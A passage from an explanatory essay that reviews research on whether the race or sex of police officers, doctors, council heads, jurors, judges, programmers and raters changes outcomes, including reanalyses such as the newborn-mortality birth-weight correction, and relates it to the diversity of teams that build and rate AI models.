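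In Chicago, socialisation did not make officers act alike. The police department's internal culture was strong enough that a city task force condemned its "code of silence", yet Black and white officers on the same beat behaved quite differently. The gaps barely changed when Ba and colleagues adjusted for officers' length of service. That adjustment is not a direct test of socialisation, which would require checking whether Black and white officers who joined together become more alike over the years. Socialisation may still have narrowed the gap.

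If Meier and Xu are right, contagion would make the Chicago figures too small. The way the researchers counted stops has a similar effect. Most stops involve two officers, and the researchers counted these stops once for each officer. A Black officer and a white officer who patrol together therefore have nearly the same record, which makes the measured gap smaller.

To detect contagion, researchers have to look for changes among white officers instead of comparing them with minority officers. Li (2021) did this in *Spillover Effects of Minority Representation on Majority Bureaucrats' Behavioral Change*, using several years of traffic stops in two states, and linked Latino colleagues, but not Black ones, to less profiling by white officers. Critical mass might explain the difference, or white officers' views of Black drivers might be harder to change. But nobody assigned the colleagues at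 random, and a police force that recruits more Latino officers may also be retraining its white ones.

The economist Roman Rivera, who also worked on the Chicago study, has examined whether officers who trained with a more diverse group at the police academy behave differently later. Rivera (2021) notes substantial evidence of such effects among students and jurors, but says that economists have rarely studied them in the police.

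### Newborn deaths in Florida

In 2020 Brad Greenwood, Rachel Hardeman and two colleagues reported that Black newborns in Florida were more likely to survive if their doctor was Black. Hardeman's school, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, announced the finding in *Black newborns die less when cared for by Black doctors* and estimated that having Black doctors care for Black newborns could prevent about 1,400 deaths in the United States each year. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the study in her 2023 dissent from the Supreme Court decision against the University of North Carolina's use of race in admissions.

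The data covered hospital births from 1992 to 2015, and the team recorded each doctor's race from photographs found online. About 0.3 percent of white babies died, whatever the doctor's race. Among Black babies, 0.9 percent died when the doctor was white and 0.4 percent when the doctor was Black.

The main regression had this form:

D = b₁N + b₂P + b₃(N × P) + controls + e

D is 100 if the baby died in hospital and 0 otherwise, so the results are in percentage points. N is 1 if the newborn is Black, and P is 1 if the physician is Black. The important number is b₃, which measures how much more difference a Black doctor makes to a Black baby than to a white one. Like An and colleagues' measure for girls and women teachers, it would be zero if Black doctors were better or worse than white doctors by the same amount with every baby.

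With no controls, b₃ was −0.49 percentage points. It shrank to −0.13 when the team controlled for insurance, date of birth, hospital, the individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses. About 0.8 percent of Black newborns died, so even the smaller estimate would mean roughly a sixth fewer deaths.

Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, noticed that none of the sixty-five diagnoses recorded a birth weight below 1,500 grams. In 2007, babies that small made up 3.3 percent of Black newborns and 1.2 percent of white newborns in the United States, but 81 percent of Black newborn deaths and 66 percent of white newborn deaths. The sixty-five were the most common diagnoses, and hospitals record such weights under thirty separate codes, each too rare to make the list. The most common diagnosis of all was a code for a single baby born in hospital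 without a caesarean, which indicates little about the baby's health.

Borjas and VerBruggen obtained the same data, reproduced the original result almost exactly, and then changed which health conditions they controlled for. All four estimates below include the other controls.

| Health conditions in the regression | b₃ (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 65 most common diagnoses | −0.136 | 0.052 |
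| None | −0.131 | 0.052 |
| Whether birth weight was under 1,500 grams | −0.033 | 0.039 |
| The thirty separate codes for such weights | −0.014 | 0.034 |

Controlling for 65 diagnoses barely changed the estimated effect. A single control for birth weight reduced it by about three quarters, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

### The effect of leaving out birth weight

This is omitted-variable bias, which arises when a variable left out of a regression affects the outcome and is also related to the factor of interest. Its size is easy to calculate here.

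Let g be the amount by which a very low birth weight raises a baby's risk of dying. Let d_B be the gap between Black and white newborns in how often they have such a weight, among babies with Black doctors, and let d_W be the same gap among babies with white doctors. A regression that leaves out birth weight will then be wrong about b₃ by

bias = g × (d_B − d_W)

Leaving out birth weight would not bias the estimate if birth weight had no effect on survival, because g would be zero, or if the gap were the same for both groups of doctors, because d_B and d_W would cancel.

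In Florida, very low birth weight raised the risk of death by about 18 percentage points, whichever race the doctor was. Among babies with white doctors, 3.37 percent of the Black newborns and 1.12 percent of the white newborns were that small, so d_W was 2.25 percentage points. With Black doctors the shares were 1.42 and 1.26 percent, so d_B was only 0.16 points. This gives

bias = 18 × (0.0016 − 0.0225) ≈ −0.38 percentage points

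which is more than three quarters of the original −0.49.

Among Black newborns treated by white doctors, about 34 per thousand have a very low birth weight, compared with 14 per thousand among those treated by Black doctors. Each of those 20 additional babies is about 18 percentage points more likely to die than a heavier baby, so white doctors would lose three or four more babies per thousand even if all doctors provided identical care.

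Controls for hospital and doctor had already removed much of this imbalance from the full regression. In that regression, the difference between d_B and d_W falls to about 0.6 points and g falls to about 15. The formula then gives a bias of roughly −0.1, which matches the change from −0.136 to −0.033.

Black doctors look after a larger share of Black newborns than of white ones. But among the smallest Black babies, that share falls to about 10 percent, roughly the same as for white babies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Are Black Newborns More Likely to Survive With Black Doctors?* A baby's health therefore helped determine which doctor it got, perhaps because the smallest babies go to intensive care specialists, few of whom are Black. In Chicago, by contrast, a calendar largely determined which officers patrolled on a given day.

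Adding controls can also bias a result. Borjas and VerBruggen tried a regression with all 4,050 diagnoses in the data, and again found no significant effect. They trust that result less, because some diagnoses, such as an infection caught in hospital, may result from poor care. If white doctors' Black patients caught more infections, controlling for infections would hide part of the harm. Birth weight doesn't have this problem, since hospitals record it before the doctor treats the baby.

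The re-analysis does not rule out an effect of the doctor's race. The estimate of −0.033 and its standard error are still compatible with an effect of −0.1 points, or about one in eight deaths among Black newborns. The effect remained significant, at about −0.12, when Borjas and VerBruggen controlled for birth weight but not for hospital. It lost significance when they compared babies in the same hospital, so some of it may reflect differences between hospitals. The data concern the doctor who looked after the baby. Medical Brief, a health news site, suggests studying the mother's obstetrician, who might affect whether a baby is born so small.

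Greenwood and colleagues had warned that omitted variables might explain part of their result. They gave Borjas and VerBruggen their file on doctors' race, and Greenwood guided the two through the original work. VerBruggen calls the original team "extremely helpful" in The College Fix's *Harvard scholar refutes claim black babies get better care from black doctors*. Greenwood and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply.

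### Black men's choices in Oakland

Newborns can't trust a doctor or decide to take a test, so a doctor's race can affect their survival only through the care the doctor and hospital provide, or through what their parents do. Adults can also respond to the doctor themselves, and the best experiment on doctors' race found a clear effect on what patients chose.

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black male doctors. Each man chose which preventive services he wanted, such as a diabetes test or a flu vaccination, and could change his mind after meeting the doctor. Before the meeting, men in the two groups chose about the same number of services. Afterwards, those with a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, especially the more invasive ones.

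Meeting any doctor made the men want more services, but meeting a Black doctor had a larger effect. J-PAL's *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services* reports that 60 percent of men with a non-Black doctor had their body mass index measured, and that a Black doctor raised this by 16 percentage points. The proportional differences were larger for tests that require more trust. According to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (2018), Black doctors increased diabetes screening by 47 percent and cholesterol screening by 72 percent. The men were also 29 percent more likely to talk to Black doctors about other health problems.

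Random assignment meant that sicker or more cautious men were no more likely to get a white doctor, which rules out the sorting that misled the Florida team. It does not show why the men changed their minds. They may have trusted a Black doctor more, which would be symbolic representation, or the Black doctors may have explained the tests better or spent longer persuading them. The doctors may also have differed in ways other than race, as in the Tennessee classrooms.

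Alsan and colleagues estimated that Black doctors could close 19 percent of the gap between Black and white men in deaths from cardiovascular disease. That estimate is much less certain than the experimental results, because the researchers observed men agreeing to tests and had to assume how many would go on to get treatment and live longer because of it.

Other research on doctors and patients has the same weakness. A 2026 systematic review, *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*, found that the benefits of a shared race were most consistent in communication, trust and satisfaction, and less consistent in clinical outcomes. Much of the evidence is observational. Patients who look for a doctor of their own race may expect to get on better with one, and that expectation may partly explain their satisfaction.

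## Village councils, juries and panels of judges

Village councils, juries and panels of judges are the closest human equivalents of a team that drafts an AI specification. A council's decision about where to dig a well affects thousands of people at once, while teachers, police officers and doctors mostly deal with one person at a time. Jurors and appeal judges hear individual cases but decide them together, so each member can influence the others. These groups are also unusually well suited to research, because a process close to a lottery determines who heads certain councils, who turns up for jury duty and which judges sit together.

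### Reserving the head of the council for a woman

A 1992 amendment to India's constitution gave elected village councils more power over local spending, and reserved a third of seats and a third of headships for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in five to fifteen villages. It looks after drinking water, roads and public buildings, and helps decide who gets welfare. The head is the only full-time member and cannot veto a majority decision, but has significant control over the council's final decisions, according to J-PAL's *Influencing the Provision of Social Services through Mandated Female Representation in Policymaking*.

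*Women as Policy Makers*, by Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), describes how officials chose which headships to reserve for women. Officials listed the councils in each district by an administrative serial number that predated the reform, with separate lists for headships already reserved for disadvantaged castes or tribes. On each list they reserved the first council for a woman, then the fourth, the seventh and so on. At the next election they started from the second. A council's serial number is unrelated to its voters' preferences, such as whether they want a female head or a new well, so the effect is the same as random assignment. Chattopadhyay and Duflo rebuilt the list for one district in West Bengal and confirmed that officials had followed the rule.

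Without such a rule, a researcher would have to compare places that elected women with places that didn't, and voters who elect women may already care more about what women want. Women also rarely won without a reservation, heading 6.5 percent of the unreserved councils in the West Bengal sample and 1.7 percent of those in Rajasthan.

### Water and roads

Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed public works in 161 councils in West Bengal and 100 in Rajasthan. To find out what women and men wanted, they counted the formal complaints and requests that each had brought to the council. J-PAL gives these figures:

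| | Share of women's complaints | Share of men's complaints | Effect of reserving the headship for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 9 more facilities |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | Condition 18% better |
| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 2.6 more facilities |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | Condition 8% worse |

The results for roads are the most persuasive. Roads improved in the state where women complained about them more than men did, and deteriorated in the state where women complained less. If women had simply been more diligent heads, roads should have improved in both. Chattopadhyay and Duflo checked whether the women's inexperience, poorer backgrounds or lower chances of re-election could explain the results, and found no evidence that they did. Still, the pattern rests on four comparisons in two districts.

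A standard theory of elections predicts no effect at all, because candidates of either sex would promise whatever the median voter wants and then deliver it. Chattopadhyay and Duflo used a model in which candidates cannot bind themselves to promises. In slightly simplified notation, the policy that results is

x = αw + (1 − α)μ

where w is what the head wants, μ is what the local elite wants, and α, between 0 and 1, is the head's share of influence. Replacing a man who wants w_m with a woman who wants w_f changes the policy by α(w_f − w_m). The change is zero if women and men want the same things, and also if the head has no real power.

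The women in charge spent more on what women in the district generally wanted, apparently because they wanted it too. But within a district, they didn't spend more on water in the villages where women had complained about it most. This is a weaker kind of active representation than the term suggests, and it works only if the woman in charge has fairly typical priorities.

### A much larger retest

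Later studies have had mixed results on whether reserving the headship changes spending. Green, Singh and Sood review them in *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*. Ban and Rao studied 106 councils in southern India, where women cared more than men about water and sanitation, but found no effect on either. Janhavi Nilekani ran 286 tests on councils in Karnataka and found six significant differences, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level. By contrast, Deininger and colleagues surveyed 242 villages across sixteen states and found that people spent less time fetching water after reservations. Cassan and Vandewalle found in a national survey that women in charge were much more likely to act on women's preferences.

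Green and colleagues then returned to Rajasthan with data on 4,351 councils, compared with 100 in the original study. They used the reservations of 2005 and 2010, which officials there assigned by lottery, and official records of public works from 2011 to 2019. They found no meaningful effect on the amount or type of work, even for drinking water. They also compared councils that had reserved the headship for women for four terms in a row with councils that had not reserved it in any of those terms, and again found no meaningful effect. Data from Uttar Pradesh gave the same result.

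The sample is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation of the missing effect. But the retest covered later years and did not include West Bengal, where Chattopadhyay and Duflo had found the larger increase in water facilities. It also used official records, whereas they had surveyed the works in the villages. The original findings may therefore have been right for their time and place, but they are not good evidence that reserving a headship for a woman usually changes what a council builds.

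Women and men wanted different things in Ban and Rao's councils, so the lack of an effect there suggests a low α in the model. Green and colleagues note that a woman may hold the office without much power because her husband governs through her, male rivals block her, or she does not yet know how the council works.

### When party matters more than caste

India also reserves council headships for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, used a natural experiment in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar to study whether these quotas helped those groups. They surveyed voters, council members, council presidents and officials, and found that the quotas had only weak effects on who received benefits.

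Their explanation is that party ties cut across caste. Suppose a president from a disadvantaged caste belongs to one party, and half the caste supports its rival. If the president gives jobs to the party's supporters, some people of that caste will get jobs, but others will lose out to party supporters from higher castes. The caste as a whole may gain almost nothing, even though the president has plenty of discretion and uses it.

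According to EGAP's research brief on the study, *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, belonging to the president's party may have raised a villager's chance of a job or benefit by as much as 30 percent. Nobody assigned parties at random, so this is weaker evidence than the result for caste. In a survey experiment with invented candidates, villagers were more likely to vote for someone from their own party than from their own caste, though they expected about as much benefit from either. That experiment measures what villagers expect of politicians, which may differ from what politicians do.

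Among police officers in Chicago and Houston, race predicted behaviour better than party did. A likely reason for the difference is that a patrol officer doesn't need a party's nomination to keep the job, while a council president who wants another term often does. Party discipline can therefore have much the same effect on behaviour as socialisation, even if the president's own values never change.

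### Jury pools in Florida

Florida courts use six-person juries for all felony trials except those that could end in a death sentence. Researchers can't measure how a jury's racial make-up affects its verdict simply by comparing juries, because lawyers help choose the jurors. Each side may reject several potential jurors without giving a reason. A prosecutor with a weak case against a Black defendant may try harder to keep Black people off the jury than a prosecutor with a strong one. All-white juries would then hear weaker cases, and researchers comparing verdicts couldn't separate the effect of the jury's race from the effect of the evidence.

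Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by comparing jury pools, the groups of about 27 people from which the lawyers and judge select each jury. In the two counties they studied, a computer program picked people from a list of licensed drivers, then picked each pool from those who came to court that day. The program had no information about the defendants or the charges. Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the pools' racial make-up was related to features of the cases, and found two significant links out of 48, about what chance would produce.

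Fewer than one in twenty potential jurors were Black, so 36 percent of pools had no Black member and most of the others had only one or two. These are the shares of defendants whom juries convicted of at least one charge, across 712 trials between 2000 and 2010:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Black person in the pool | 81% | 66% | 15 points |
| At least one Black person in the pool | 71% | 73% | −2 points |

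Having a single Black person in the pool was associated with a 17-point change in the gap. Given the number of trials, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller. The estimate stayed about the same when Anwar and colleagues controlled for the age and sex of the pool, the year and the county.

The size of the effect is surprising because lawyers seated a Black juror in only about 40 percent of the trials where the pool contained one. Anwar and colleagues suggest that Black people in the pool who were not seated affected verdicts indirectly. Suppose a prosecutor can reject six people and wants to remove the six least likely to convict. If one of them is Black, the prosecutor has to keep a white person who would otherwise have been rejected, so the jury is more lenient even though the Black person was sent home. A study of only the seated jurors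 would miss this effect.

Black jurors who did serve may also have influenced white ones. Samuel Sommers ran mock trials of a Black defendant and found that racially mixed juries deliberated longer and discussed more of the facts than all-white ones. White jurors on mixed juries were also less likely to vote to convict, even in a vote taken before deliberation. The jurors' arguments can't explain that early difference, which could instead come from white jurors not wanting to appear prejudiced.

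Anwar and colleagues couldn't measure the strength of the evidence, so the Florida data do not show which verdicts were right. All-white pools may have produced juries that were too harsh on Black defendants, too lenient on white ones, or both. But the results can't be explained by jurors of one race being stricter with all defendants. If that were the only difference, adding a Black person to the pool would have moved conviction rates for Black and white defendants in the same direction. Instead, the rate fell for Black defendants and rose for white ones, so jurors of at least one race must have judged similar evidence differently depending on the defendant's race.

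Discretion probably helps explain why one person could matter so much. Prosecutors tend to drop hopeless cases, and defendants who expect to lose often plead guilty, so the evidence is disproportionately open to argument in the cases that reach a jury. The effect was especially large for drug charges, where the gap with all-white pools was almost 25 points, and was not significant for property crimes.

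### Panels of three judges

US federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, and each judge casts a vote. Scholars have long argued about whether women on these panels vote differently from men, and whether men vote differently when they sit with a woman. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, counted more than thirty earlier statistical studies, of which about a third found clear effects, a third mixed ones and a third none. They set out four theories that make different predictions:

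| Theory | Do women vote differently? | Do men vote differently beside a woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Women see the world differently | Yes, on most issues | No |
| Women judges represent women | Yes, on women's issues | No |
| Women know more about some matters | Yes, on those matters | Yes, on those matters |
| Training and selection make judges alike | No | No |

Boyd and colleagues tested the theories in thirteen areas of law, including abortion, disability, the death penalty and environmental protection. Female judges were on average much more liberal than male judges, so in a simple comparison, a difference caused by politics might have looked like one caused by sex. The researchers therefore matched each woman's vote with a vote by a man of similar politics and seniority in a similar case. They used the same method to compare men who had sat with a woman and men who had not.

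"Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging" found consistent differences between male and female judges in only one area, sex discrimination at work. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to vote for the person who alleged discrimination. Men were 12 to 14 points more likely to vote that way when a woman sat on the panel with them.

With thirteen areas tested, one could show a difference by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect on men, because the estimate is more than four times its standard error. The difference between women and men is much less certain, because it is only about twice its standard error and was not significant in the unmatched data once the researchers added controls.

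The unmatched votes suggest why the second comparison is harder to make. Boyd and colleagues' estimates imply that women voted for the person alleging discrimination about 44 percent of the time, men who sat with a woman about 43 percent, and men on all-male panels about 30 percent. A researcher who compared women only with the men on their panels would have found almost no difference, which is the contagion problem Meier and Xu pointed out.

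These results fit the theory that women judges bring knowledge that their colleagues find useful. Many women lawyers of that generation had experienced discrimination at work and could tell a male colleague why an employer's explanation sounded false. But the men may also have wanted to avoid a dissent, or avoid looking prejudiced, as white jurors perhaps did in Sommers's mock trials. Deference to the majority is a less likely explanation, because it would have moved the woman's vote toward those of the two men.

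This result counts partly against the salience explanation. Many scholars would have called abortion, affirmative action and sexual harassment women's issues too, but Boyd and colleagues found no effect in any of them. The lack of an effect in harassment cases is some evidence against salience, because women cast about as many votes in those cases as in the discrimination cases. In the abortion cases they cast only 27 of 297 votes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It is debatable whether the knowledge theory predicts an effect in harassment cases. Boyd and colleagues argue that the theory applies mainly to discrimination at work, but they acknowledge that audiences for their paper disagreed.

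### How many members it takes

The Florida result is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 15 percent, since one person in a pool of 27 is less than 4 percent. One juror in six is already 17 percent, and one judge on a panel of three is 33 percent. Yet that juror or judge may be the only member of their group in the room, a position in which Kanter expected a person to have little influence. Percentages estimated in large organisations are therefore a poor guide to groups this small. Boyd and colleagues could not test whether a second woman would have had any further effect, because too few panels had two.

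The rules for reaching a decision probably matter more. A jury has to be unanimous, so one determined juror can prevent either verdict, although research suggests that the majority usually gets its way. On a panel of judges two votes are enough, so the men could have outvoted the woman. Their votes changed anyway, which suggests that a lone member can have influence without the power to block a decision.

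A group with a large minority of seats may still lose votes. In 1993 West Bengal reserved a third of council seats for women but did not yet reserve any headships. Women won 36 percent of the seats, well above the usual threshold, but the councils chose a woman as head in only 196 of 3,324 cases, or about 6 percent, according to Chattopadhyay and Duflo. The head was the only office with real power, and the state introduced a separate quota for heads five years later.

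Quotas may work better when they cover council seats as well as the leadership. In parts of India called Scheduled Areas, the law reserves half of the council seats, as well as the leadership, for disadvantaged tribes. For *Representation and Development Across Groups*, Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale examined nearly a quarter of a million villages, comparing those on either side of the cut-off for these quotas. They found that the quotas significantly increased the tribes' gains from a national programme that provides paid work. Dunning and Nilekani had found little benefit from reserving the presidency. The difference may be that leaders in Scheduled Areas have allies on the council, which would fit Meier and Xu's argument about critical mass, but the two studies also covered different places and benefits.

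## Engineers who built a prediction program

When a computer program underrates women, the cause may be the people who wrote it or the data they trained it on. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a field experiment to separate the two explanations. The experiment predates current language models, and its engineers built small, single-purpose programs. But the researchers assigned working conditions at random and measured how each finished program treated men and women, which is rare in research on AI teams.

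### Predicting mathematics scores

About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict how well people would do on a mathematics test, using the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 people whose scores they hadn't seen. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions against real scores.

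Four fifths of the engineers were students at a machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Of all the engineers, 29 percent were women. Fifty-two percent were East Asian, 28 percent white, 15 percent Indian and about 5 percent Black or Latino.

A computer assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received a representative sample of people to train its programs on, and the other three received a skewed sample made up of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this a "dataset of convenience" in their registered plan for the experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* A program trained on such a sample will tend to underestimate women. Of the three groups with skewed data, one got no help, another got a reminder that the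 data might be biased, and the last got the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the incentives, such as how accurate an engineer's program had to be to pass.

To measure bias, the researchers gave each program pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex, much as in a paired-prompt test. If a program predicts 270 points for a man and 262 for an otherwise identical woman, the eight-point difference is due to sex alone. That difference could be accurate, because men and women with the same education and work history might score differently. The researchers therefore also needed the true scores to check the predictions.

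### Biased data and biased programmers

Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers who had the representative sample wrote less biased programs, and about two thirds of that benefit came directly from the better data. The other third came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had good data, presumably because each hour of work improved the program more. Klein, reporting on a seminar Cowgill gave at MIT, writes that for this reason both the data and the programmers mattered.

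Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. The same was true of engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers.

The study could have missed a small difference between groups. With about 116 women and 284 men, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 standard deviations in how biased their programs were. Only about 20 engineers were Black or Latino, so a difference between them and the others would have had to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably.

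The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions, but it did little about bias. Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the advice may have been better at the job to begin with, so their success doesn't show what the advice would do for everyone.

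The finding that data caused most of the bias also depends on how skewed the researchers made the sample. With a milder skew, the data would have mattered less relative to differences between engineers. And the engineers had to use the data they received. At a company, a different team might choose better data or notice sooner that women were missing from it.

### Two programs that make the same mistakes

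Two programs written by men were more likely to be wrong about the same people, in the same direction, than a program written by a man and one written by a woman. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging team members' predictions across demographic groups improved accuracy.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows why. Two programs are each right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the error of their average prediction has a standard deviation of

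10 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

When ρ is 0.8, this comes to 9.5 points. Both programs usually overrate the same people, so averaging cancels little of the error. When ρ is 0.4, one program more often overrates a person whom the other underrates, and the figure falls to 8.4 points.

Adding more programs of the same kind helps surprisingly little. For n programs, the formula is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

| Correlation between errors | One program | Average of two | Average of a very large number |
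|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

Two programs with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore more accurate together than any number of programs with a correlation of 0.8.

Averaging programs' predictions makes them more accurate but not necessarily less biased, because it cannot cancel an error that every program shares. If a man's program and a woman's program both rate a woman five points below an otherwise identical man, so will their average. The men's programs were not detectably more biased than the women's, but they were more like one another. VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected its headline and text.

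Cowgill and colleagues describe the information gained by averaging across gender as "uncorrelated". That can't be true of the programs' total errors. If a well-qualified engineer was ill on test day and scored badly, every program would have overrated that person. The description presumably applies to the part of the error that differs between programs, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller than a correlation of zero implies.

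The gain also depends on how good the added programs are. What the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem makes this precise:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions

More varied predictions help only if the average squared error stays the same. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the theorem does not guarantee this, since the newcomers who add variety may also add error. In the engineers' case, the newcomers did not add error, because programs by men and women predicted scores about equally well.

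Other research suggests that demographic variety usually brings only a small gain. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* sets out three conditions for a small mixed group to beat a uniform one when its members estimate a number. People's social identity has to predict their estimates, its effect has to be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates have to fall on opposite sides of the truth. If men guess that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, women guess 50,000 and the answer is 70,000, a mixed group does worse than a group of women. The engineers' programs could meet the third condition more easily because each made 20,000 predictions. A man's program and a woman's could have the same average error and still err in opposite directions for thousands of people.

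A team can also make its errors less correlated without changing its members. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports experiments in which some people made intuitive judgements and others analytical ones. Averages that mixed the two were more accurate than averages of either kind alone, even in an experiment where the analytical judgements were individually better. A company could ask two engineers of the same background to use different methods.

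The same arithmetic applies when a company averages raters' scores. Similarly, testers add little if they all find the same failures.

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests several possible explanations, including overlapping training text, similar preference training and similar architecture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer or architecture, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Neither study examined who worked at the companies. But if three companies with different staff build models whose errors correlate at about 0.8, changing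 the staff at one may not make its model's errors very different.

### Limits of the experiment

Cowgill and colleagues could assign training data at random, but not an engineer's sex or race, so their estimate of the data's effect is much more certain than any comparison between men and women. Women who join a machine-learning bootcamp may differ from the men there in education, experience or confidence, which could produce correlated errors or hide a difference in bias. The registered plan mentions comparing men with other engineers but not measuring correlated errors, so the finding about them may have come from exploring the data.

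The engineers also worked alone. Averaging two programs shows what a team could gain by combining finished work, but not what its members would learn from each other. On panels of appeal judges, the largest effect of adding a woman was on how the men voted. This experiment could not measure whether a woman engineer would persuade a man to check how his program treated women.

The task also gave the engineers' values little chance to affect their programs. Each prediction had one correct answer, and the engineers earned grades or prizes for accuracy. Because the 20,000 people were a representative sample, a program that underrated women would be less accurate, so engineers had a reason to fix it whether they cared about fairness to women or only about their grade.

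In the terms used for bureaucracies, the task was highly salient but allowed little discretion. Stereotypes about women and mathematics are as salient to women engineers as girls' results were to the women teachers in Texas, but the engineers could choose only how to reach the target. People who write an AI specification partly choose the target itself, for example when they decide how much benefit of the doubt the model should give a man who complains about the police. The experiment is good evidence that women don't automatically write fairer code, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if they could help choose the target.

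### Experiments with more room for judgement

In *Studying the Transfer of Biases from Programmers to Programs* (2020), Johanna Johansen and two colleagues reported that programmers' cultural background affected how they programmed. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) identifies six ways a diverse team may help detect and reduce bias, such as questioning assumptions about the data. It describes how teams work but doesn't measure whether their systems treat people differently.

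In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues asked pairs of software engineering students to set priorities for 24 possible features of an imaginary bank's AI lending system. Eight features would make the system fairer, eight risked discrimination and eight had nothing to do with fairness. One of the risky features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their sexual orientation only afterwards. Of the 27 pairs, 13 included at least one LGBTQ student.

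| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ student | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features given the lowest priority (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given the highest priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The difference in the total is small, and the researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few pairs. Pairs with an LGBTQ student scored higher on one part of the total, rejecting risky features, but lower on the other, strongly supporting fair ones. They may have been more alert to discrimination, or they may have given lower marks to every feature. The title's claim that diversity "promotes" fairness is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The students never built the system, so nobody could test whether their choices would have changed who got a loan.

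A larger experiment studied researchers who weren't building AI. Seventy-one teams received the same data and had a lot of freedom in how to answer a politically charged question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared the teams' estimates with the views on immigration that their members had stated beforehand. Borjas also re-analysed the Florida births. Teams that favoured immigration estimated more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and five analytical choices accounted for about two thirds of the difference. If that result held up, it would show how people's values can affect a technical product even when everyone has the same data.

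But the raw difference between the two kinds of team was only 0.033. It rose to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when Borjas and Breznau controlled for other features of the teams, especially their academic disciplines. The effect here became clear only with controls, whereas in Florida, controlling for birth weight removed most of an effect. Borjas and Breznau argue that discipline affects both people's politics and their methods, so leaving it out would bias the comparison.

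Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl disputed this in a published comment. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant link in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. The result also depended on how the original analysis classified disciplines, which in effect removed four teams from the comparison. The link disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl used a classification that kept those teams in. Few of the teams opposed immigration, though, so researchers' views could still have a modest effect that the data don't show.

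## Raters from different groups

The engineers who predicted mathematics scores had true scores to aim at, but no test settles whether a model's answer is rude or understanding, so the backgrounds of the people who rate answers can influence their ratings more. A new rater pool would change the finished model only if the new raters judged the same answers differently and the difference survived training. For example, if women scored every answer half a point lower than men but ranked the answers in the same order, a model trained on the rankings would learn the same thing from both groups. Researchers have often compared groups' ratings but have seldom trained a separate model on each group's.

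### Different ratings of the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did both. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed them answers to 1,761 prompts, most of them provocative questions about women and men. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each rater scored five answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale. The qualities included toxicity (rudeness, threats and attacks on groups) and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings and taking them into account). About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

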